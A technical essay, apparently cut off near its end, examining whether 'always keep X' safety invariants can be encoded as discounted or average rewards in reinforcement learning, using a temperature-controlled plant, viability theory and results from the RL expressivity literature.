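# Encoding an "always keep X" requirement as discounted or average reward

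## Invariants, rewards and a plant that must stay within bounds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number it receives after each step. An invariant is a requirement that some condition X hold at every step, with no end date. For example, the temperature must stay within safe limits, or two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. A step at which X does not hold is a breach. Engineers who want a learning controller to respect an invariant often write it into the reward, for instance by subtracting a fixed amount at each breach. This works only if the controller that collects the most reward also keeps X, which depends on how the rewards are added up and on what else earns reward.

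US law imposes invariants on nuclear reactors. A rule in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires a reactor's technical specifications to include safety limits on important process variables, and requires the reactor to shut down if a variable exceeds its limit. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, publishes the specifications for the ANO-1 plant in Arkansas, which require the coolant pressure to stay below 2750 pounds per square inch. This limit has no expiry date and applies in Modes 1 to 5, which run from power operation down to cold shutdown.

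### States, actions and policies

The standard model of a controller and its surroundings is the Markov decision process. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state and transition probabilities. A state is a full description of the plant at one step, and an action is what the controller does in that state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. For any s and a, these probabilities sum to 1 over all s′.

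"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Anything in the plant's past that still affects those probabilities, such as a missed inspection, must therefore be part of the state.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Alur and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the whole history so far and to choose randomly among actions; a policy that depends only on the current state is called "positional". Together, a policy and the transition probabilities determine a probability distribution over infinite histories (a state, an action, the next state, the next action and so on). Each policy therefore has an expected reward and a probability of never leading to a breach. In reinforcement learning, the controller does not initially know the transition probabilities and has to learn from samples.

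The per-step reward R(s, a, s′) is a number that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The same transition therefore gives the same reward on the first day as after ten years, whatever happened in between, unless the state includes some record of it.

### Two ways of adding up

An infinite history brings infinitely many rewards, and their plain total is often useless: one unit per step forever adds up to infinity, and so do two units per step. Discounting gets round this with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ to the power t as much as one now. If r(t) is the reward at step t, the discounted value of a policy is

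V = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

where E stands for the expected value over all the histories that the policy may produce. With γ at 0.9, one unit per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

The alternative is the average reward, also called the gain, which weighs all steps equally and takes the long-run mean:

ρ = lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[ r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T−1) ]

Three steps with rewards 4, 2 and −3 have a discounted sum of 4 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.81 × 3 = 3.37 at γ = 0.9, and a mean of (4 + 2 − 3)/3 = 1. If the order is reversed, so that the loss comes first, the discounted sum falls to −3 + 1.8 + 3.24 = 2.04, while the mean is still 1. If the original three rewards repeat forever, the discounted value is 3.37/(1 − 0.9³), about 12.44, and the gain is 1.

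A running average of rewards can swing up and down forever without settling, so Alur and colleagues take its lower limit. Policies can also tie on gain, the long-run average reward. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) requires an optimal policy to have the highest gain and also the highest bias, which measures how far the early rewards run above or below that average. Textbooks often rank policies by gain alone. The gain may also depend on where the plant starts, unless the process is "unichain", which means roughly that each policy ends up circulating in one set of states, whatever the start. A plant that a single breach can close for good is not unichain, since the same policy may keep it running forever from one state and leave it permanently closed from another.

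### What an invariant demands of a history

Computer scientists worked out the logic of "always" for programs that never stop. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, give programs that control industrial plants as an example. They treat a property as a set of infinite histories, so a history either satisfies the property or does not. An invariant is the set of all histories in which X holds at every step.

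Such a set has a lopsided relation to evidence. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, make this the definition of a safety property, the wider family to which invariants belong: if a history violates the property, some finite opening stretch of it already contains the damage, and no continuation can repair it. Say the plant's band runs from 60 to 80 degrees. A history that opens 70, 74, 83 violates the invariant whatever comes next. A history that opens with a million readings of 70 has not yet satisfied it, because the next reading may be 83. (The family is wider because a safety property may also compare steps, as in "the temperature never falls from one step to the next". An invariant looks at each step by itself.)

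Three other requirements sound similar and behave quite differently. Manna and Pnueli separate all four by how often the good thing has to happen.

| Requirement | Manna and Pnueli's name | In the plant | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Safety | The temperature is in the band at every step | Yes | No |
| At least once | Guarantee | The temperature reaches the band at some step | No | Yes |
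| Infinitely often | Recurrence | The temperature returns to the band again and again | No | No |
| From some point on | Persistence | The temperature settles in the band for good, after any finite number of misses | No | No |

Persistence is the easiest class to confuse with an invariant. It only requires the plant to stay within bounds from some point on, so a plant that overheats a thousand times in its first year and never again satisfies it, despite breaking the invariant the first time it overheated. The guarantee class matters because violating "always in the band" means satisfying the guarantee "out of the band at least once". Keeping the invariant is therefore the same problem as never reaching a state outside the band.

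In a random environment, a policy may keep the invariant in some runs and break it in others. Alur and colleagues score a policy by the probability that its run satisfies the property. A score of 0.99 on the invariant means a 1% chance of any breach over the whole infinite run, which is a far stronger claim than a 1% chance of a breach per year.

### Within bounds and already doomed

If the plant's only coolant pump failed a minute ago, the plant may still be at 70 degrees, in the middle of its band. X holds now and will hold at the next step, perhaps even for an hour, but no action available to the controller can keep it holding indefinitely.

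Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) address this in *Safe Value Functions* with viability theory, the mathematics of systems that must stay within constraints. A state is viable if some policy can avoid a breach forever from there, and the set of all viable states is the viability kernel. They point out that instructing a controller to avoid failure at each step is not enough, because it can comply and still reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. A plant inside the kernel can stay there indefinitely, but once outside, it will breach within finite time whatever the controller does. The invariant is therefore lost when the plant leaves the kernel, which may happen long before any thermometer shows a problem.

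The usual way to prove an invariant, as Manna and Pnueli describe it, is to show that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. "The temperature is in the band" often fails the second requirement, because the temperature may leave the band at the next step whatever the controller does. "The state is viable" is easier to preserve, because from a viable state at least one action always leads to another viable state. A controller that keeps choosing such actions also keeps the temperature in the band.

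Massiani and colleagues study deterministic systems. In a plant where every step carries some small risk of a breach that no action removes, no policy can guarantee that a breach never happens, so strictly speaking no state is viable. Policies can then differ only in how likely a breach is and how soon it comes. Even in deterministic systems, it takes some work to establish how large a penalty must be for reward alone to keep a controller inside the kernel.

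### The plant

A plant that must keep its temperature within a range forever can illustrate most of the argument. Its controller makes two choices at every step.

One choice is whether to inspect. An inspection reduces the immediate reward by 1 unit. Skipping it avoids that loss but makes a breach certain exactly L steps later, where L is called the delay to breach, and no later inspection can prevent it. With L = 3, skipping the inspection at step 10 leaves the temperature in the band at steps 11 and 12 but puts it outside at step 13. At steps 11 and 12 the plant is within bounds but not viable, because the breach is already unavoidable.

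For the model to be Markov, the state has to include more than the temperature. Two plants at 70 degrees have different futures if one of them missed an inspection two steps ago, so temperature alone does not determine the transition probabilities. The state therefore also includes a countdown for each recent skipped inspection. The controller can see these countdowns, so the example does not depend on hiding the danger from it.

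The controller also chooses between normal and high output. High output earns g extra units per step but raises the hazard from h to h + q, where h may be zero. The hazard is the chance of a breach at each step given that none has happened yet. If h is zero and no skip is pending, the plant is viable because the controller can avoid a breach forever by inspecting every time and running at normal output.

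Skipping an inspection brings a small, certain gain and a certain breach at a known date, whereas running at high output brings a gain at every step and a breach at an unpredictable time, which could be the next step or years away.

Suppose finally that the designer subtracts a penalty p, a finite amount, at each breach. Leaving out whatever the plant earns in any case, the reward at a step is then

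r = (1 if the controller skips the inspection) + (g if it runs at high output) − (p if the step is a breach)

After a breach, the plant may recover and keep running, or it may close for good and earn nothing more. The ANO-1 specifications allow for some recovery. If the coolant pressure exceeds its limit while the reactor is operating, the staff have one hour to restore the pressure and shut the reactor down. In Modes 3 to 5, they have five minutes to restore the pressure. They must also notify the NRC within the hour. The invariant is violated at the first reading over the limit, and meeting these separate requirements does not restore it.

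### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. If it is true without restriction, some reward must express "keep the temperature in the band forever".

Later work has put conditions on the hypothesis. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories and show that a per-step reward can represent them exactly when they obey five axioms. Four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 1 throughout gives the undiscounted total or the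 average. Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, where they prove that no single per-step reward can express certain tasks from three classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-averse tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what is possible as well as what happens. A bare invariant belongs to none of these classes, although a plant that must stay in its band and also make money comes close to having several objectives.

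Invariants test the hypothesis because a sum of rewards lets gains elsewhere offset a breach. In the plant's reward, ignoring timing, the penalty for one breach equals the reward gained by skipping p inspections or by running at high output for p/g steps. Under an "always" requirement, no number of skipped inspections makes up for a breach.

Researchers still try to translate such requirements into rewards. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025) uses a simple reward, 1 in a safe state and 0 in any other, and has the controller maximise its long-run average. The paper proves that the best average achievable from a state determines whether the system can stay safe from there with a required probability.

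## What it means for a reward to encode an invariant

A designer who writes a reward for the plant hopes that whichever controller collects the most of it will also keep the temperature in the band. That hope contains four separate demands:

1. Every optimal policy keeps the invariant.
2. The reward ranks all policies, good and bad, in the same order as the invariant does.
3. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward nearly keeps the invariant.
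4. One reward works whatever the plant's transition probabilities are.

A reward can meet one of these demands and fail the others, so a proof that it "expresses" an invariant means little unless the reader knows which demand the proof covers.

### Optimal policies, in one plant or in all

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who has a task in mind and a learner who receives only rewards. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of some fixed length. In the strict version, a per-step reward realises a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. The paper also studies a looser version, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. The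 strict version is the natural one for a bare invariant, because the acceptable policies are those that never lead to a breach, and the invariant gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

Alur and colleagues use a slightly different test. Their "optimality-preserving translation" is a computable function that takes the states, the actions, the starting state, the requirement and a label on each state marking whether X holds there, and returns a reward. Every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the requirement. For an invariant, this means that no other policy has a higher probability of never breaching it. Some policies that keep the invariant may be suboptimal for the reward, which is useful if the plant also has to make money. The translation does not take the transition probabilities as input, so the same reward must meet this condition whatever they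 are.

A reward faithfully encodes an invariant in a given plant when all its optimal policies there satisfy the invariant as well as any policy can. Meeting this condition in every plant with a single reward is much harder. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a common reward, whenever one exists, for a finite collection of environments with the same states and actions.

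### The easy case

Suppose the reward is −1 at every breach and 0 at every other step. A policy is perfectly safe if the probability of any breach over the infinite run is 0. If the plant has at least one such policy, then for every discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, the policies that are optimal from the start state are exactly the perfectly safe ones.

The proof is short. Let b(t) be the probability, under a given policy, that step t is a breach. The discounted value of the policy is

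V = −[ b(0) + γ·b(1) + γ²·b(2) + … ]

No term inside the brackets is negative, so no policy scores above 0. A perfectly safe policy has b(t) = 0 at every step, so it scores 0 and is optimal.

Conversely, suppose a policy scores 0. None of the terms is negative and they add up to 0, so each term is 0. Since γ^t is positive, b(t) is 0 for every t. The probability that a breach ever occurs is at most b(0) + b(1) + b(2) + …, which is also 0, so the policy is perfectly safe.

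This does not depend on the size of γ, because a breach only has to bring the score below 0. In the plant with L = 3, a controller that skips only the inspection at step 10 causes a breach at step 13. Its score is −0.9¹³ ≈ −0.25 at γ = 0.9 and −0.5¹³ ≈ −0.0001 at γ = 0.5, both below 0.

Massiani and colleagues prove the deterministic version in *Safe Value Functions*. Failure is final in their model, so the discounted sum of breaches is γ to the power of the time of failure, which is 0 only if failure never happens. They remark that the result does not need discounting, and that they keep the discount so that they can combine breaches with other rewards later. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) keep the deterministic dynamics but allow policies that choose at random and plants that go on running after a breach. They also replace the fixed penalty of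 1 per breach with any penalty whose expected discounted sum is positive exactly for the unsafe policies. Whether a penalty has this property does not depend on γ. For instance, a designer may start penalizing as soon as the plant leaves the viability kernel, and they note that starting this early reduces how large the penalty must be when it is combined with other rewards.

### Policies below the top

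The proof covers only the policies with the highest score. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, think that considering only these policies is too weak a test. Any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some reward, so by this test the question of what rewards can express becomes "rather trivial". They also point out that it is often impossible to find an optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward needs to put the imperfect policies that training does find in the right order. For the same reason, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of stating objectives by the policy orderings each can produce.

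An invariant ranks policies by their probability of never breaching. No discounted per-step reward reproduces that ranking in the plant, even if the designer knows the dynamics completely. Suppose the controller skips each inspection with probability θ, and the first breach closes the plant permanently. The probability of never breaching is 1 at θ = 0 but 0 at any θ > 0, because the controller is then certain to skip an inspection eventually and a breach follows.

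A discounted value cannot jump like that, because it changes continuously with θ. A reward that gave every positive θ the same score, as the invariant does, would have to give θ = 0 that score too, and the safe policy would no longer score higher than the others.

For the reward of 0 and −1, the value works out as

V = −θ·γ^L / (1 − γ·(1 − θ))

With γ = 0.9, L = 3 and θ = 0.001, this policy's value is about −0.0072, compared with −0.73 for a controller that never inspects. The policy is therefore within 0.01 of the optimum even though it is certain to breach.

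This also violates the condition on nearly optimal policies. Alur and colleagues require that for every tolerance ε on the requirement there is a tolerance ε′ on the reward, such that any policy within ε′ of the best reward is within ε of the best probability of satisfying the requirement. In the plant, no ε′ is small enough, because some smaller θ always falls within it. This failure matters most when the controller is learned, since learning usually produces nearly optimal policies.

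### A list of allowed actions

Many tasks fail even the test on optimal policies. Abel and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this, but if a per-step reward makes both optimal, the two policies that use the same action in both states are optimal too.

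Skalse and Abate show in their Proposition 1 that a set of policies is the optimal set for some per-step reward exactly when it can be defined by giving each state a non-empty list of allowed actions. The set then contains every policy that chooses only from those lists, with any probabilities, and no others.

We can turn the lists into a reward by giving a reward of 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other, and the argument from the easy case applies again. We can also recover the lists from a reward using Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. All optimal policies share the same Q*, so the allowed actions in s are those with the highest Q*(s, a).

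"Optimal" here has to mean optimal from every state. A policy that is optimal only from the start state can do anything in states it never reaches. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can give two policies different start-state values if they differ only in such states.

Separate lists of optimal actions for each state cannot tie the choice in one state to the choice in another, so no reward expresses the robot's task. If "always north" and "always east" are both optimal, north and east are on every state's list, so a policy that zigzags between them is optimal too. The restriction also affects randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues drew 200 such sets for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share that had one fell as the policies within a set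 became less alike. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies can be characterised by a reward with several components.

A designer who knows which transitions are possible can express an invariant by choosing the allowed actions separately for each state. In a viable state, the designer allows an action if every state it may lead to is viable. In any other state, the designer allows every action, since none can guarantee the invariant.

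These lists are never empty, because every viable state has an action that keeps the plant viable. A controller that starts in a viable state and always chooses a listed action never breaches. If it chooses an unlisted action in a viable state it can reach, it has some chance of landing outside the viability kernel, where every policy has some chance of a breach. The perfectly safe policies from a viable start are therefore exactly those that choose a listed action in every state they can reach. In the plant with h = 0 and no skip pending, the only listed action is to inspect and run at normal output.

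Other work on safe control uses the same idea. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues define a "viable set" of state-action pairs that keep the plant viable. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a viable policy as one that selects only viable actions, but requires viability only with high probability and over a finite horizon, which is weaker than an invariant. For example, if the delay to breach is 100 steps and the horizon is 50, a plant that has just skipped an inspection still counts as viable.

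The designer can also use the lists to define a second reward, which gives −1 for each action off the list. From a viable start, it has the same optimal policies as the reward that gives −1 for each breach, but the penalty arrives when the inspection is skipped instead of L steps later. Penalizing breaches requires only a thermometer, whereas to penalize actions off the list, the designer must first work out the viability kernel. That requires knowing which transitions have a probability above 0, but not their exact probabilities.

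### What breaks the encoding

If a perfectly safe policy exists and nothing besides keeping the invariant earns reward, then a simple per-step reward therefore makes exactly the perfectly safe policies optimal, at any discount factor. Four complications invalidate this result, most of them by making a step of the proof fail.

The proof relies on no reward term being positive, which is no longer true when other rewards are added. If skipping an inspection earns 1 unit, or high output earns g, the return can exceed zero, and a policy that breaches the invariant may outscore one that does not. Whether it does depends on the penalty, the discount factor and the time before the breach.

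The proof also assumes that some policy scores 0, which is impossible if every policy carries some risk. Suppose one inspection in a thousand fails. A controller that always inspects then has the same breach risk as the one that skipped with θ = 0.001, and it is certain to breach eventually. Suppose also that the plant offers an overhaul, at the start only, that causes a breach at step 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise makes the plant safe permanently. By the invariant, the overhaul is far better because it has a 99% chance of never breaching, compared with 0% for constant inspection. But at γ = 0.9 the overhaul scores −0.009 and constant inspection scores −0.0072, so the optimal policy is the one that is certain to breach. At γ = 0.99 the scores are about −0.0099 and −0.088, so the overhaul is optimal. The misranking at γ = 0.9 would not matter if a perfectly safe policy were available,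 because that policy would score higher than both.

A designer who does not know how often inspections fail cannot tell which of those discount factors is high enough. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, at any γ, is right for all transition probabilities. The lists of allowed actions do not help, because the designer cannot write them without knowing which transitions are possible. "Stay among viable states" is a modal task in Skalse and Abate's sense, since whether a state is viable depends on what the controller could do from there. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can reproduce a modal task's policy ordering in any one known environment, but that, except in degenerate cases, no single ordinary reward can do so in all environments.

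The last step of the proof fails for average reward. A discounted sum of breach probabilities is 0 only if each of them is 0, but their long-run average is 0 whenever breaches are rare enough. If the plant can recover, a controller that lets it overheat once and then always inspects has the same average as one that never lets it overheat. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves a similar result for a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Even when the dynamics are fully known, no per-step reward works under averaging, because a car that never visits the station earns the same average as one that visits once. The paper solves this by letting the reward depend on a finite memory of what has happened so far.

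## How discounting makes a distant breach cheap

A reward of −1 per breach works at any discount factor as long as nothing else earns reward. Once skipping an inspection earns 1 unit, the controller has to weigh that unit against the breach it causes, and the discount factor largely decides which is greater. A penalty p that arrives T steps from now lowers a policy's value today by

present cost = p · γ^T

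For a penalty of 1,000 units and γ = 0.99, the cost shrinks quickly:

| Steps until the breach (T) | 0.99^T | Present cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 366 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 6.6 |
| 688 | 0.00099 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.04 |

In the plant, skipping an inspection earns 1 unit now and causes a breach L steps later, so skipping increases the discounted return whenever the discounted penalty, p·γ^L, is below 1. This penalty falls from 1.003 units at L = 687 to 0.993 at L = 688, so the controller switches from inspecting to skipping.

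Suppose the plant recovers after each breach and keeps running. Skipping an inspection gains the controller only 0.007 units, but the comparison is the same at every step, so the controller never inspects. It collects 1 unit at each of the first 688 steps. From then on, the temperature is outside the band at every step, for a net loss of 999 units per step, forever. The total discounted value is about +0.69, compared with 0 for a controller that always inspects.

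If the first breach closes the plant permanently, the threshold is even lower. One skipped inspection already guarantees the closure, so skipping the rest adds no further penalty, and the controller can collect one unit of reward at every step until the plant closes. If the plant earns no other reward, skipping gives a higher discounted return than inspecting from L = 239 onward.

At γ = 0.99, each tenfold increase in the penalty raises the threshold by only 229 steps. The discount factor matters much more. With the penalty still at 1,000 and a plant that recovers, skipping earns the higher return once the breach is at least 66 steps away at γ = 0.9, and at least 6,905 steps away at γ = 0.999. The length of a step also matters, as Pitis (2019) points out for discount factors in general in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. The threshold of 688 steps at γ = 0.99 is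 almost two years if the controller acts once a day, 29 days if it acts once an hour and about 11 minutes if it acts once a second. An engineer who speeds up the control loop without changing γ therefore makes the controller more short-sighted in real time.

### A breach that the controller can still prevent

A good reply to this argument is that a breach 1,000 steps away may reduce today's discounted return by only 0.04 units, but the controller does not have to deal with it today.

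Suppose a repair would prevent a breach at step 1,000, and the controller can order it at any time up to step 997. The repair reduces reward by 1 whenever it is ordered. At step 0, the discounted penalty for the breach is only 0.04, so the repair is not worth ordering. At step 997, the breach is three steps away and its discounted penalty is 970, so the controller orders the repair.

The best plan at step 0 is to wait and repair at step 997, and it is still the best plan when step 997 arrives. Even from step 0, the breach reduces the discounted return by 970 times as much as the repair, which reduces it by 0.99^997, or about 0.000044 units.

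Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study when plans stay the same in this way. They let an agent weight future rewards differently at different ages, and prove that its plans are consistent in every environment if and only if its later weights are proportional to its original weights. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the only consistent choice is γ^t, which they credit to the economist Robert Strotz.

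With other ways of discounting, an agent can put off collecting a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the next two steps. It can collect one reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. Waiting one more step always looks better, so the agent never collects it. An agent that discounts by γ^t collects the reward after a finite wait. A controller that counts only the next two steps might likewise postpone a repair until it was too late.

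The reply is correct for any breach that the controller can prevent cheaply until shortly before it happens. More generally, suppose the last chance to prevent a breach at step T comes L steps earlier and costs c. Taking that chance is better than letting the breach happen if

c · γ^(T−L) < p · γ^T, which simplifies to c < p · γ^L

T has dropped out, so it makes no difference how far in the future the breach lies. The longer the delay L between the last chance to act and the breach, the more discounting weakens the incentive to prevent it.

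Consistency does not help with that delay, because a controller can consistently carry out a plan that was bad from the start. In the plant with L = 688, a controller that has skipped every inspection since step 0 reaches step 688 with the temperature out of the band. It then skips again, because an inspection at that point could prevent only the breach at step 1,376, and the discounted penalty for that breach is still slightly less than 1 unit.

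### Cars and cracks

For many machines, a breach happens soon after it becomes unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes a car that is too close to a pedestrian, and moving too fast, to stop in time. This state is not viable, but it can last no longer than the car takes to brake to a standstill, which limits how far ahead the controller has to look.

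Thomas and colleagues test their method on simulated robots that must not fall over or, in one case, touch the ground with their heads. They use γ = 0.99 throughout and look 10 steps ahead. A penalty that arrives 10 steps after the point of no return keeps 90% of its weight, so discounting does little harm here. They guarantee that a large enough penalty keeps the controller safe, assuming the delay between the point of no return and the penalty has an upper limit. The required penalty grows exponentially with that limit.

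Slow damage is different. For example, a crack in a coolant pipe might lengthen a little each day and burst the pipe in ten years, causing the plant to overheat. Suppose the controller acts once a day, with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1,000.

If a welder can mend the pipe until a week before it bursts, L is 7 days. At that last chance to prevent the breach, its discounted penalty is 932 units, so the controller will choose any repair that costs less, regardless of the ten-year delay.

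Now suppose the only way to prevent the crack is to coat the pipe before the builders seal it in concrete. L is then the full ten years. Measured from the day the controller decides, the breach lowers the discounted return by about a ten-trillionth of a unit, so the controller will not buy the coating at any realistic price.

Wear can also fall between these two cases, because repairs often become more expensive as damage spreads. Suppose a patch costs 1 unit until 700 days before the burst, and after that the plant must replace the whole pipe for 2,000 units. On the last day for a patch, the discounted penalty for the breach is 0.88 units, so the patch is not worth buying. Replacing the pipe is never worth it either, since it costs twice the full penalty. The plant remains viable until near the end, but the controller lets the pipe burst because it maximises reward and no repair ever costs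 less than the discounted penalty.

### "Always" becomes "until a random deadline"

Discounting has a second interpretation, which makes clear what requirement a discounted reward expresses in place of "always".

Let τ be the step of the first breach, or infinity if there is none. Pay the controller 1 unit at every step before τ and nothing from then on. (If the first breach closes the plant, a per-step reward can do this. Otherwise the reward has to remember the breach.) Multiply the discounted sum by 1 − γ, so that a plant that never breaches scores exactly 1. The expected score is then

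S = (1 − γ) · [ P(τ > 0) + γ·P(τ > 1) + γ²·P(τ > 2) + … ]

Next, imagine that after every step a coin ends the task with probability 1 − γ, whatever the controller does. Let D be the last step before the task ends. For D to equal t, the task must survive t tosses and end on the next one, which has probability (1 − γ)·γ^t. These are the same weights that appear in S, so

S = P(D = 0)·P(τ > 0) + P(D = 1)·P(τ > 1) + … = P(τ > D)

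The score is therefore the probability that the task ends before any breach. The task lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, or 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove this identity for controllers that must stay safe while adapting to an unfamiliar task. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses the same kind of random deadline in control theory.

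The interpretation also applies to penalties. Under it, the task is still running at step T with probability γ^T, so the middle column of the table above lists survival probabilities. A controller that discounts a breach 688 steps away acts as though the plant had only about a 1 in 1,007 chance of still running by then.

A policy can score very high under a random deadline and still be certain to breach. If the controller skips the inspection at step 0 and L is 688, the temperature will leave the band at step 688, but S is 0.999. A plant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaching at each step after the first will also breach eventually, but its S is 0.91 at γ = 0.99, 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.09 at γ = 0.9999. For any one policy, S approaches the true probability of never breaching as γ approaches 1, but Alur and colleagues showed that no fixed γ is high enough for every environment.

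*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) adopts the random deadline on purpose. It proposes a logic for stating tasks in which "always q" means that q holds for the next k steps, where k is random and follows the distribution of the coin tosses above. The paper makes this change because a learner cannot reliably satisfy the original "always". Even a tiny constant risk per step makes a breach certain eventually, and no fixed number of trials is always enough to tell a tiny risk from none. With a random deadline, a small error in the estimated risk changes the score only slightly.

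### Reasons for discounting

Discounting has several justifications, and not all of them apply to a plant meant to run indefinitely. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discount factors that describe something real about the problem, such as an interest rate or a chance that the task will end, from "artificial" ones that the designer adds to make the problem easier to solve.

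**Finite sums.** Averaging avoids infinite totals just as well, so this is no reason to prefer discounting.

**Learning.** Discounting also helps learning algorithms converge, and this reason does apply to the plant, however long it will run. Many algorithms estimate each state's value from the estimated values of the states that may follow, and repeat this until the estimates settle. With a discount factor γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest gap between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so they converge to the same answer from any starting guess. An update with this property is called a contraction.

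For an invariant, the undiscounted equation may not determine the probability of staying safe. If a safe state always leads back to itself, its probability of staying safe forever, V, must equal the same probability one step later, so V = V, which every number satisfies. The discounted version used by Li and colleagues is V = (1 − γ) + γ·V, and its only solution is V = 1. They introduce the discount to get a unique solution, and so does *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In both cases the random deadline is a by-product of getting the algorithm to converge.

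Discounting also makes learning less noisy. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists lower variance and smaller approximation errors among discounting's benefits, since distant rewards are hard to estimate. A γ close to 1 slows learning. In a grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found that a standard algorithm needed a γ of about 0.83 to learn the policy with the best average reward. Lower values led to worse policies, and higher ones took longer to converge. They ask whether it is ethical to run a suboptimal policy "in perpetuity" because somebody chose the wrong criterion, which is a fair question for a plant that must maintain an invariant.

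If the plant may close at any time for outside reasons, it may close before a distant breach can happen, so it is right to give distant breaches less weight. But the discount factor then has to match the actual chance of closure. With hourly steps, γ = 0.99 implies that the plant will last about four days on average. An expected life of 40 years would require a γ of about 0.999997. With that γ and a penalty of 1,000, skipping an inspection would increase the discounted return only if the breach were at least 276 years away. If the plant has no expected end, this argument does not justify discounting.

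A constant γ also implies that the controller's actions do not affect when the task ends, which is false for any plant that a breach can close. The designer can instead put the chance of closure into the transition probabilities, where it can depend on the state and the action.

Nobody is likely to know the closure rate exactly, and this uncertainty gives distant breaches much more weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the right weights when the rate is constant but unknown. If the designer's best guess is 1% per step, with an exponential distribution around it, the chance that the plant is still running after t steps is 100/(100 + t). A breach 1,000 steps away then carries a penalty of 91 units instead of 0.04, because the true closure rate may be much lower than 1%. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting, which is known for making people change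 their plans. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies, though, that the controller's plans stay consistent if it keeps the weights it had at step 0 instead of resetting t to 0 at every step.

One reason to discount the plant's profits is that people often prefer to have money sooner and can earn interest on it. This reason doesn't apply to an invariant, because a breach at step 10,000 violates it just as much as a breach at step 10.

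### The dispute in economics

Economists have argued for a century about whether to discount distant harms. Pitis credits Tjalling Koopmans with giving the first axioms for discounted utility in 1960, and notes that this line of work mostly concerned streams of consumption or income. He adds that nobody has shown that a fixed discount factor suits preferences in general.

Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Climate change made the question urgent. The *Stern Review* (2006), which the British government commissioned, discounted future welfare by only 0.1% a year, while William Nordhaus used 1.5% and argued that discounting should fit the returns people earn on investments. A harm 200 years away keeps about 82% of its weight at Stern's rate and 5% at Nordhaus's, before any allowance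 for future people being richer.

The argument from investment returns also applies to the plant. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to interest of about 1.01% per step, so one unit saved by skipping an inspection grows to 1,007 units after 688 steps, enough to pay a penalty of 1,000. If the penalty is a fine, skipping the inspection is a sound investment, but an invariant must hold regardless of what breaking it would save.

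Stern based the 0.1% rate on the chance that humanity would not survive to experience the harm, rather than on impatience. The rate again represents a random deadline.

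## Why no single discount factor works in every environment

A higher discount factor moves the random deadline further away, but no single value, even one as high as 0.9999, is high enough for every plant. A comparison of two policies shows why.

In this version of the example, the overhaul is still available only before the plant starts, but its risk of an immediate breach rises to 5%. Policy A orders the overhaul. Policy B runs the plant as it is, with a hazard of h at every step after the start, so its chance of lasting t steps is (1 − h)^t. For any h above zero, A has a 95% chance of keeping the invariant forever, and B has no chance.

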